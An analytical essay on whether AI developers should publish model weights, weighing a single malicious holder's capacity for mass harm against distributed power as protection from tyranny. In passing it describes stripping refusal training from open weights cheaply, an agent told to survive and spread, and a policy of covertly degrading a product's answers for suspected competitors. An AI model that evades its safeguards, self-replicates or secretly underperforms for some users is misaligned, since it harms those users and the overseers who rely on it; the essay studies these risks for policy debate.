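# Open-weight AI: does the danger from one misuser outweigh the protection many users give against tyranny?

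## What open-weight release is, and how harms and protections add up

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its trained parameters, the weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and users reach it only through the developer's service. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude models are closed. Three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, publish the weights of models that come close to them. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether developers should keep publishing weights as models grow more capable. Opponents fear that one malicious person could use a published model to cause mass harm, while defenders fear that a few people will control the most capable systems and nobody else will have anything comparable. Much of the dispute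 depends on how many people it takes to cause each danger and how many it takes to prevent it.

### Weights, downloading and fine-tuning

A language model predicts what text comes next by turning the text it is given into numbers and combining them with its weights in a long series of multiplications and additions. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions are good, and it is expensive. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimates that DeepSeek used about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train V4-Pro, a model it released in April 2026. The result of training is a set of files. Anyone who downloads them, usually from the online repository Hugging Face, gets everything the training produced and pays only for storage.

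A person with the files can also fine-tune the model, which means resuming its training on a smaller set of new examples, such as legal documents or texts in a language that the developer neglected. LoRA, a cheap version of fine-tuning, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers to go with them. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning too, but they run it on their own machines, where they can monitor it.

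Most open-weight models are not open source in the strict sense, because their developers withhold the training data and training code, though many people call them "open source" anyway. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without the data and code, while the weights alone are enough to repurpose it. The weights are therefore the part that matters for questions of misuse and control.

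A closed model becomes an open-weight one when its developer publishes the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. Moonshot put the model on its website and its paid interface on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) explained that outside developers could not yet inspect, modify or run it themselves. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) dates the release of the weights to ten days later.

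### The controls a developer loses

Every request to a closed model passes through the developer's servers. The developer can log it, screen it with a second program (a classifier), limit how many requests a customer makes, close an account, or withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the loss of these options as permanent once a developer releases a model's weights.

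A developer that releases a model's weights first loses the ability to monitor its use. It cannot see who runs a copy or for what purpose, and cannot trace a harmful use back to a person. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that the developer loses any reliable way to label what the model produces, because a watermark applied on the company's own servers does not follow the weights to another computer. Concordia AI, a social enterprise for AI safety, produced the framework jointly with Z.ai, which publishes some of the strongest open weights, so opponents of release are not the only ones who recognize these losses.

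Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. That training is stored in the weights, so it remains after release, but someone who downloads the weights can often remove it with further training. The classifiers used around a closed model can't make up for this, because whoever runs a private copy decides whether to use them.

Open-weight release makes updates voluntary. When the developer of a closed model fixes a flaw, the fix reaches everyone, because all users share one version. A developer of open weights can publish a corrected version, but as Tse and colleagues observe, it reaches only those who choose to adopt it, and anyone who prefers the flawed version will keep the old files.

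A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall them afterwards, because copies remain on private machines and their owners can pass them on. Licences forbid certain uses, but Özcan and colleagues consider such licences hard to enforce.

Open and closed models differ less sharply than this list may suggest. Tse and colleagues concede that customers have used paid fine-tuning services to override the safeguards of closed models, and that a company sees only part of what its customers do with the answers. The control that a developer loses by releasing weights also passes to users. AISI lists among the benefits of open weights that an organisation can run them without sending any data to the provider, and that no provider can change or discontinue a model the organisation depends on.

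### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was the largest open-weight model when it was released. Moonshot AI's own announcement, *Kimi K3*, ranks it behind two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and ahead of the others that Moonshot tested. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and has since released GLM-5.3. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents a newer family of models and reports that the 375-billion-parameter version ranks first or second among open-weight models on most tests of coding and agentic work (tasks in which the model uses software tools over many steps). The models compared include GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 and Inkling, and GLM-5.2 remains far ahead on hard scientific problems. American companies also release open-weight models, including Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 and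 OpenAI's gpt-oss, but these are smaller.

The open-weight lag is the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI put it at four months on average from January to late May 2026. Epoch measured the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and counted the days since the most recent date on which the leading model of any kind was not significantly better. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (August 2025, 150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025, 153.5). GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored 159.4.

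Four months is best read as the low end of the lag. The average rose to six months when Epoch replaced the "not significantly better" test with a requirement that the open-weight model score strictly higher. Epoch also gives two reasons why the true gap may be greater: open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their makers tune them harder to the public ones, and the leading closed developers do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, uses different data and also suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap, by almost a factor of two. Its private tests may overstate the gap, however, since they often run the open models through outside hosting companies, where a poor installation can lower scores.

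On cyber tasks alone, AISI reported in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed closed models by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. It also tested the models on simulated company networks. On one network, which requires a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI trusts the network result less because it has few such networks and they contain no active defenders. It warns against applying any of these figures to other fields, such as biology.

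A lag in months can also hide the size of the gap in ability. In April 2026, the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI has recorded. GLM-5.2 came out two months later, at the level closed models had reached in February. This is why CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could judge GLM-5.2 probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release and still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In October 2026, a new entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of findings, ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models in cyber skills and placed it 6 to 7 months behind the closed leaders. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the two figures do not show that the gap has widened since the summer. Together they suggest that defenders with access to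 the best closed models have roughly half a year before similar abilities become available to everybody.

### Downloading a model and running it

Not everybody who downloads a model can run it. The main obstacle is memory. To answer at a useful speed, a computer has to keep all the weights in the fast memory of its graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI arithmetic. Moonshot stores each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights in a compressed format of about four bits, or half a byte, so the weights take up about 1,400 gigabytes, not counting the working memory needed to run the model.

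vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a set of instructions from the makers of a widely used program for running models, estimated just before the release that Kimi K3 would need 1,680 gigabytes of GPU memory. It asks for at least eight GB300 chips, which are among Nvidia's most advanced, and for several machines to serve many users at once. A server with eight of the older H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes, which is too little, and the user who wrote *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* joined two of them to get the model working. According to Northflank, a company that sells cloud hosting, Moonshot itself recommends 64 or more chips for production use and has published no minimum.

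Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 31B has 31 billion parameters, about a ninetieth as many as Kimi K3. Stored at four bits each, they take up about 16 gigabytes, which a well-equipped laptop can hold.

There are makeshift options between the data centre and the laptop. Kimi K3 is a "mixture of experts": its weights form 896 blocks, called experts, and only 16 of them help produce any one token (a word or a piece of a word), so about 104 billion parameters are active at a time. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a user's post on Hugging Face, therefore proposes keeping the weights in the ordinary memory of a second-hand server, with a GPU to help. Ordinary memory is much slower than GPU memory, and a model that runs too slowly can be useless for demanding work. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for a single attempt on its simulated networks. A machine that handled ten tokens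 a second would need almost four months to get through them, though it could take less time if some were existing text, which computers process faster than they write new text. The owner of such a machine could ask Kimi K3 questions but could not make full use of it.

Someone without the hardware can rent a server and load a private copy of the model, which gives much the same independence as owning the server. Others use a hosting company that runs the model for them, which costs little. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus. The hosting company can read these customers' requests and close their accounts, just as the provider of a closed model can, though some hosts promise to keep no data.

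Here, a holder is a person or organisation that has a copy of the weights and can run them. Download counts are a poor guide to the number of holders, because many people who download a very large model cannot run it, and those who can may pass on uncounted copies. Tse and colleagues sort holders by what they can do with a copy: ordinary users, who run models as they find them; skilled developers with a single machine, who can fine-tune cheaply; professional teams, who can retrain a whole model; and well-resourced actors, whose means are comparable to the original developer's. For the largest models, they expect the danger to be concentrated among the well-resourced actors. But they note that one competent team can alter a model and publish the altered version, which ordinary users then need only download.

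The hardware barrier also falls over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that once the best models reach a level of performance, models small enough to run on a consumer GPU match it within a year or less. On that record, abilities that at first needed a data centre have moved to good home computers about a year later, and more people have gained them as a result.

### Four ways in which individual actions combine

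When many people hold a model, the outcome depends on how their separate actions combine, and economists have a small set of rules for this. Jack Hirshleifer set out three of them in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), an article on public goods, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they contributed. Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be what each of n people contributes, and let G be what the whole group gets.

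Under the sum rule, G = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. A collection for a colleague's leaving present works this way. Money counts the same whoever gives it, and one person who holds back reduces the total by no more than their own share.

Under the minimum rule, which Hirshleifer called the weakest-link case, G equals the smallest contribution. In his example, each family on a low-lying island builds the dyke along its own stretch of coast. If nine families build to three metres and the tenth builds to one, the sea floods all ten once it rises above one metre. The nine gain nothing by building higher, but everyone would be protected up to two metres if the tenth family added one more.

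Under the maximum rule, also called best shot, G equals the largest contribution. For example, when a family searches the house for a lost key, the whole family benefits if one person finds it, and the others' efforts make no difference.

Economists who study public goods also use a threshold rule, under which G is zero until contributions reach a level T and complete once they do. If it takes five people to push a car out of the mud, the first four achieve nothing by themselves and a sixth adds nothing.

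If each person either acts or does not, the maximum and minimum rules are special cases of the threshold rule, which requires at least k of n people to act. It becomes the maximum rule when k = 1, because one person acting is enough, and the minimum rule when k = n, because the result fails if anyone does not act.

Hirshleifer was interested in how hard people work under each rule. On the island, a family that neglects its dyke floods itself along with its neighbours, so it has little temptation to leave the work to others. In a best-shot case the temptation is strong, because everyone can wait for the ablest to act. Hal Varian applied the analysis to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), and let people differ in how much they value reliability and how great a burden effort is to them. Where reliability depends on total effort or on the best effort, the person with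 the most to gain relative to that burden sets the level and the others ride free. Where it depends on the weakest link, the person with the least to gain by the same measure sets it. Varian also found that adding people tends to make a total-effort system more reliable, but a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone very careless.

### The asymmetry argument

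Opponents of release can use these rules to argue that once a developer publishes the weights of a sufficiently capable model, a single capable misuser is enough to cause mass harm, while the model protects against tyranny only when many holders use their copies together. They conclude that developers should refuse to release such models.

A capable misuser here is a holder of the model who wants to cause mass harm and has the skill, materials and time to try. Tyranny here means rule by a person or small group that uses AI to seize power, or to hold it without the consent or cooperation of others. The definition includes cooperation because rulers have so far needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse an order, and AI could take over part of their work. The would-be tyrant may be a head of state, a military faction or the leadership of an AI company, but a company that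 only dominates its market does not count. Defenders of release, including the signatories of a July 2026 industry letter, argue that widely shared models keep power distributed and so make such rule harder to establish.

The argument treats safety from mass harm like the dyke on Hirshleifer's island. Safety is only as high as the restraint of the least restrained holder, which makes the harm a weakest-link harm that occurs if any one holder causes it, whatever the others do. But every family on the island wants to stay dry, whereas a capable misuser wants to cause the harm. The argument treats freedom from tyranny like the car in the mud, as a threshold protection with a large k. Both classifications could be wrong for particular cases. Some misuse, such as fraud, follows the sum rule, with each offender adding a limited amount of damage. Some protection may be best-shot protection, which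 the single most successful defender can supply for everyone, so that k = 1 for protection as well as for harm.

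## The case against release: one malicious holder is enough

The asymmetry argument has five premises:

1. Among the people who obtain a published model, at least one will want to cause mass harm.
2. The model lets that person do it.
3. Nobody else can reliably stop them.
4. Protection against tyranny needs coordination among many people, and publishing weights does not supply it.
5. Nobody can undo a release.

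All five premises are empirical, so evidence could refute any of them. Hardly anyone disputes that a release is permanent. Whether one person could use a model to cause mass harm depends on the model, so the argument could fail for the open-weight models of 2026 and succeed for those of 2028. The conclusion that developers should refuse to release weights also rests on a value judgement, because someone could accept all five premises and still think the other benefits of open weights are worth a small chance of catastrophe.

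### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Much of the reasoning about malicious holders goes back to *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as at least 15 per cent of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

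The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States cannot watch their citizens closely enough to stop every individual or small group from breaking the law. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

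Bostrom's main illustration is a counterfactual, "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a battery, a piece of metal and some glass were enough, and that the physicist Leo Szilard realised this in 1933. Szilard could not explain the danger to his colleagues without spreading the secret. If he persuaded the US government to ban nuclear physics, the students and professors forced out would wonder why, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would find the method anyway. Governments could seize batteries and glass, but some people would have hidden theirs. Bostrom still expects nihilists, extortionists and the merely curious to destroy many cities.

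He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual and that no punishment would deter them. One in a million is about 8,000 people today. Only those who can also run a sufficiently capable model matter here, so a malicious holder is more likely for a model that fits on a laptop than for one that needs a data centre.

Bostrom suggests that halving the number of willing attackers might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to cause devastation with a new technology. If one, ten, a hundred and a thousand are about equally plausible, a halving covers only about 0.3 of one tenfold step, which removes about a tenth of the risk over a range of three such steps and about a twentieth over six. By the same arithmetic, halving the number of people who hold a model's weights would help little, but a developer that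 kept the weights to itself would cut that number by several orders of magnitude.

In Bostrom's "easy nukes" case, one person with a home-made bomb could destroy a city, but devastating civilisation would take hundreds of attackers. The harm therefore follows the sum rule, and the case does not show that one attacker is enough. The asymmetry argument fits another of his cases better. In "moderately easy bio-doom", five semi-skilled people work for a year and produce a biological agent that kills billions after a single release. Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years then. If the same effort produced one small nuclear device, most cities might survive.

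The claim that one holder is enough therefore depends on harms that spread by themselves. Pathogens are the obvious example. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds a capable AI agent without safeguards, which one person instructs to survive and spread. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

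### Stopping a malicious holder

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers have the advantage in biology and in critical infrastructure. An engineered pathogen multiplies while laboratories are still looking for a treatment, and many ordinary viruses still have no cure. Power grids and water systems often run software that is years out of date, because operators cannot interrupt the service to update it or because the company that made it has closed. The defender has to find every flaw, since an attacker needs only one. But they accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can be more resilient, and they would spread a technology widely if it favoured defence. The premise that nobody can stop the attacker could therefore hold for pathogens but not for browsers.

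Defenders also cannot rely on the safeguards around closed models. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a February 2026 LessWrong post, points out that nearly all the defences in an essay on AI risk by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, assume that bad actors do not have the weights. The post finds no proposal for stopping an attacker who does have them, except something like global surveillance.

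Bostrom had reached a similar conclusion by elimination. Stopping all technological development would itself be a catastrophe. Changing people's motives will not work if one unchanged person can cause the disaster, and the threat of punishment does not deter the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would destroy civilization whatever happened to them. That leaves two general remedies. Preventive policing would let a state intercept any individual or small group that began to prepare an attack. Global governance would make every state do this, since one state that refused would endanger all the others.

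Bostrom imagines an extreme form of surveillance, the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software checks the recordings as they arrive and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. At about $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. A dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to react, so he thinks such a system might have to exist before anyone knew it was needed.

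Bostrom warns that these remedies risk tyranny. Stronger social control could help despots protect themselves from rebellion. A world government would be a single point of failure, because if a sufficiently harmful ideology or interest group captured it, the new rulers might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Even a surveillance system that a government built and left switched off could make oppression more likely. Bostrom does not say whether the remedies are worth these dangers. He also leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

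Opponents of release can also use these warnings to support their case. Keeping weights private intrudes on people far less than making them wear cameras, and if dangerous models stay on monitored servers, governments have less reason to monitor everybody. Bostrom suggests something similar for biology, where a few closely monitored companies could synthesise DNA for customers, instead of anybody being able to buy a synthesis machine. A closed model is roughly like that service, because people can use it without having the weights.

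Withholding weights prevents misuse only if nearly every developer does it. If American companies keep their best weights private and a Chinese company publishes equally dangerous ones, an attacker will download the Chinese model. Forcing every developer in every country to comply would require much of the global authority that Bostrom warned about.

### Whether central control must come first

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, another LessWrong post, accepts the need for such an authority. It assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly everything, could make extremely destructive weapons cheap. Some of those weapons would be offence-dominant, meaning that defending against them is impossible or too expensive to be practical.

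According to the post, mutual threats can keep the peace among a few nuclear powers, but the more actors there are, the more likely it is that one of them is irrational or wants destruction for its own sake. Without deterrence, people would need defences against every cheap weapon. Monitoring waste water for pathogens, screening DNA orders and checking customers' identities might together defeat ordinary bioweapons. These measures might fail against mirror life, which would consist of bacteria built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules and which immune systems may not recognise. A defence against mirror life would not stop swarms of insect-sized drones. An attacker could also overwhelm a good defence, for instance by starting two pandemics at once.

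The post therefore rejects "d/acc", the strategy of developing defensive technology and distributing it widely. It concludes that a central authority must obtain superintelligence first and use its lead to deny everyone else the means of attack. It predicts that the American and Chinese governments will do this. Ordinary people could still use AI for most purposes, but only after the authority had restricted the AI's dangerous abilities.

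If even one cheap and unstoppable weapon is possible, this is a serious argument against giving everyone the means to design it, but nobody knows whether one is. The post also does not support its claim that the cost of defence grows exponentially with the number of threats and attackers while the cost of attack grows only linearly. Its conclusion applies to systems far more capable than today's open-weight models.

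The post is less convincing about tyranny. It suggests that superintelligence would make a comfortable life so cheap that a few mildly altruistic rulers could provide one for everybody. If other rulers wanted to abandon the public, the altruists could threaten them with the same unstoppable weapons. Everyone else's safety would then depend on having an altruistic ruler who had those weapons. One commenter objected that the powerful exploit people who cannot threaten them.

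Hendrycks and colleagues also fear proliferation, but they oppose a monopoly. They call it "irresponsible" to release the weights of models that can create weapons of mass destruction, and they want an international agreement against publishing any model with the abilities of an expert virologist. In their view, publishing such weights may be far more dangerous than letting a rival superpower steal them, because terrorists are far more likely than a superpower to make bioweapons. But they expect that a national project to gain lasting supremacy through superintelligence would provoke rival states to sabotage or attack it. They would leave the most dangerous models with several responsible states, each able to stop another's bid for dominance.

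They also describe nonproliferation as a temporary measure that gives governments time to make infrastructure more resilient and stockpile protective equipment. Someone can therefore believe that one malicious holder is enough to cause a catastrophe and still not want a single authority to control AI. But a balance of power between states gives less protection to people whose own government is tyrannical.

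### Why private copies might not prevent tyranny

The case against release also depends on open weights giving only weak protection against tyranny, since strong protection might justify publishing them even if one holder can cause a catastrophe. One reason to expect weak protection is that rulers have more hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's power to depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. When a developer publishes a model, citizens and rulers get the same weights, but the rulers keep the data centres, the police and the army. To challenge them, a thousand citizens with private copies would still have to trust one another, agree on a plan and act at the same time.

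Hendrycks and colleagues propose another way to give the public some leverage as AI replaces workers. Each citizen would hold a key to a share of computing power, which only they could use or lease to others. People could then withhold computing power much as workers now withhold labour. This too would put pressure on a government only if many people did it, but it would not give anyone a private copy of a dangerous model. However, a government that controlled the data centres could probably cancel the keys, whereas it could not cancel copies of a model that people had already downloaded. Opponents of open weights object that release is permanent, but that permanence is also part of what makes open weights useful against a tyrant.

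### Developers who misjudge the danger

The five premises concern malicious holders, but a well-meaning developer can also cause harm by misjudging the danger of a release. In a 2016 paper, Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the general problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several well-intentioned people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each relies on their own estimate of whether it would do more good than harm. The action goes ahead even if only the most optimistic person favours it, and that person's estimate is likely to be too high.

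Publishing weights is an action of this kind. Suppose that n developers have equally capable models and that publishing any of them would do more harm than good. Let V be the true net value of publishing, so that V is negative, and let developer i estimate it as V + eᵢ, where eᵢ is that developer's error. Somebody publishes if

V + max(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ) > 0.

This is Hirshleifer's maximum rule, applied to the largest error instead of the largest contribution. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, and V is one standard deviation below zero, a single developer publishes by mistake 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one developer does so is 58 per cent with five developers and 82 per cent with ten.

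Real developers read the same research and run similar tests, so their errors are less independent than this and the effect is weaker. They may also have commercial reasons to publish, which make a harmful release more likely but are separate from the curse. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position lean towards the judgement of the group. A developer that is alone in thinking a model safe to publish should therefore take the others' restraint as evidence that it may be wrong. If any one of several regulators could block a release, the opposite mistake of blocking a safe model would be likely, because the most pessimistic regulator would decide.

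The developer's own safety tests help less than they seem to. Toh and Jain point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) that these tests cover only the version the developer publishes. Other people then fine-tune that version, merge it with other models or connect it to software tools, and nobody has to test the results. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing.

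Because a release cannot be undone, a developer in doubt has reason to wait for better evidence, but this alone does not justify never releasing the model. Toh and Jain would withhold only the most capable models and consider open weights appropriate for models of limited ability.

### Criticisms of the vulnerable-world hypothesis

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), an early reply to Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world increasingly vulnerable to cases like easy nukes. His doubt bears on the premise that a model lets one person cause mass harm. History gives it some support, since no terrorist group is known to have had a nuclear weapon. But a single black ball would be enough for Bostrom's hypothesis, even without a trend, so a good record so far is only weak evidence against it. Hanson also warns against relying too heavily on governance,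 which is an objection to Bostrom's remedies and doesn't affect the premises about malicious holders.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, disputes the premise that nobody could stop the attacker. In an exchange quoted in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, he grants that a minor lab might release a model in 2028 as good as the best one of February 2027. But he expects that by then far more capable closed models would probably detect any terrorists using it to make a bioweapon, and would be able to find ways to limit the damage from any attack they missed. The post replies that this would require monitoring people who use open models all over the world, and that closed models are not far enough ahead. Measurements from 2026 put their lead at about half a year.

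The astronomer Milan Ćirković offers two additions to Bostrom's framework in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, and both could reduce the need for surveillance. He first objects to Bostrom's image of invention as drawing balls from an urn, because it makes invention look random and leaves governments to control people after a dangerous discovery. Technologies build on one another, so researchers could map them, identify the dangerous ones in advance and avoid developing them. If that worked, prevention could begin before any malicious person had the means to attack, which would weaken the premise that nobody can stop them. AI may be a hard case. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that developers find out what a model can do by examining it after training. Developers could still test each model then and withhold only the dangerous ones.

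Ćirković also objects to treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed group. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of it. He names this effect after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who invites aliens to invade Earth years after Red Guards beat her father to death. A fictional example cannot show how large the effect is, and a smaller residual would not refute the premise that some holder will be malicious, since one is enough. But if Ćirković is right, the two dangers in the asymmetry argument are not independent. A government that monitors everyone to catch malicious holders could create more of them, and so could a tyranny that open weights might have helped to prevent.

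## The case for release: distributed power as a safeguard

Most defenders of open weights accept that somebody will misuse a published model, but they think it more dangerous for a few people to control AI. They also expect everyone else to be able to keep malicious users in check. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, put this view in broad terms in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He expects superintelligence within the next few years and treats a balance of power as "the foundation of safety".

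### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Zuckerberg does not believe anyone can build a single AI system that is good for everybody. People want incompatible things, so one system would have to put some people's values above others'. He would rather give everyone their own AI and let people and institutions with competing interests check one another, as they do in a democracy.

He offers two thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side often has more skill and money than the other. If only one person had superhuman hacking skills, that person could break into almost any computer system, but if everyone had them, people would use them to find and repair weaknesses, making systems more secure than they are now.

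Zuckerberg wants society to make sure that defenders always keep an advantage over criminals, rather than relying on equal power. The police and the army already have more weapons and better intelligence. With AI they would also have more computing power, so they could get more out of the same model, and sometimes they would have a better model.

He also warns that if government becomes too strong relative to individuals, the result could be a totalitarian state. To prevent this, he proposes giving individuals superintelligent assistants, restricting them only when truly necessary, and including a private mode in which not even Meta can see what a person does. But he wants AI companies to give the government early versions of new models, along with engineers, so that it can secure critical systems before the public gets the finished model.

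These aims conflict, because the computing power that helps a government catch a terrorist would also help it catch a dissident. Zuckerberg could reply that the government should be stronger than any criminal but weaker than all its citizens together. The citizens would then have to act together to restrain it, and according to the asymmetry argument, private copies do not help them do that.

Much of the essay is also about access to AI, which people can have without the weights. Meta plans to offer free assistants to billions of people. A private mode would stop Meta from reading their conversations, but Meta could still withdraw the assistant, by its own choice or on a government's orders. Open-weight models would protect users from this, but Zuckerberg promises only that Meta will resume releasing "some" of them.

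He acknowledges that the balance could also fail if an AI system improved itself until it got a hundred times as much out of the same hardware, because its owner could then overpower everyone else combined. He hopes that several companies will reach this point at about the same time and devote most of their computing power to the public's goals. People with downloaded models would have little influence over whether that happened, since the best open-weight models are about half a year behind the leading models.

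### Where the courtroom comparison breaks down

Equally skilled lawyers make a trial fairer in large part because both sides know about the case and have time to prepare, a judge holds them to the same rules, and the loser can usually appeal. An attacker, by contrast, chooses the target and the moment, and the victim may notice only afterwards.

The harm from a mistake also depends on how many people it affects. A court that reached the right verdict in 99 cases out of 100 would be excellent, because each wrong verdict harms only a few people. With the same success rate, a defence against engineered pandemics would still let through one in 100, which might kill millions.

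Cybersecurity is closer to the courtroom. Most break-ins do limited damage, victims can often restore their systems, and once somebody publishes a fix, the same attack fails against everyone who installs it. Defenders can fail to stop many attacks and still come out ahead. The comparison therefore suits harms that follow the sum rule much better than a pathogen that spreads by itself.

Zuckerberg makes a different argument about biology. He points out that people have been able to synthesise harmful compounds for decades and that this has rarely become a serious problem, perhaps because it pays less than cybercrime. He wants governments to approve new treatments faster and to limit the production and distribution of dangerous materials, which he expects to be easier than limiting knowledge. He would change the strategy if harmful examples started to appear.

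Physical controls are a serious answer because they work even against someone who downloaded the model years earlier. Waiting for harmful examples is a much weaker one, because the first example could be the catastrophe and a new policy would affect only models that developers had not yet released. The good record so far is limited evidence, since it comes from a time when attackers had no capable AI. The lack of a financial motive would not deter people who want destruction for its own sake.

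Anthropic's Dario Amodei had raised the problem in a post two weeks earlier. According to the marketing-industry publication PPC Land, Amodei thinks a sufficiently capable model might let someone weaponise a pandemic virus with widely available materials. Defending against the virus would take years even in the best case, as it did under Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme. More computing power might speed up vaccine design, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute the vaccine. If Amodei is right about the materials, Zuckerberg's physical controls would fail too, because they work only if the attacker needs something that a supplier can refuse to sell.

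### Whether restriction causes the concentration it fears

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argued that safety rules could themselves create a dangerous concentration of power. He was answering a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most capable models.

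He starts from the claim that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe in itself, just as nobody can make a computer that can't be used for blackmail. A regulator who wants a guarantee must therefore limit the public to a narrow service, such as ChatGPT, without access to the model itself. The company's staff keep full access. They can study the model, retrain it and use it to build the next one, so their lead grows.

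Howard then argues that if AI is only moderately powerful, ordinary law can deal with misuse and the rules are unnecessary. If it becomes the most powerful technology in history, everyone who wants money or power will try to get full access. Some will steal the weights through bribery or blackmail. Large companies and governments will train their own models, which he thought would cost around $100 million. Others will seek senior jobs at the AI companies or the licensing agency. The rules would therefore leave the best models with people rich or ruthless enough to get them, and everyone else would have no comparable way to defend themselves.

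The risk of theft is a better reply to the asymmetry argument than Howard's other point, that most people are not "Bad Guys". One bad person is enough for the argument, so a well-meaning majority helps only if it can stop that person. If malicious people would get the weights anyway, keeping them secret mainly deprives everyone else of a defence. But theft would have to be common for this reply to work, because a few skilled thieves are still far fewer holders than everyone with an internet connection and a server. Training a rival model has also become much more expensive than Howard assumed, since a new frontier model now costs billions of dollars.

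Howard would hold people liable for harmful uses and secure sensitive equipment instead of restricting models. He concedes that if a benchtop DNA printer could make a dangerous pathogen, securing every such printer would be a big job, but he thinks it would be smaller and less invasive than controlling the world's computers. Liability would not deter attackers who did not care about being punished, so his proposal relies on securing the equipment to stop them. He also believed there was plenty of time, and cited an estimate that the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 was below 1 per cent. Zuckerberg's timetable of a few years leaves far less time to secure the printers.

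Andy Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, is closer to the opponents of release. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that more capable systems could help people make biological weapons, and he rejects "openness at all costs". But he objects to letting a handful of private companies decide who may work on the best models. His example is a policy that let Anthropic secretly worsen its product's answers for users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski thinks the company should never have assumed the decision was its to make.

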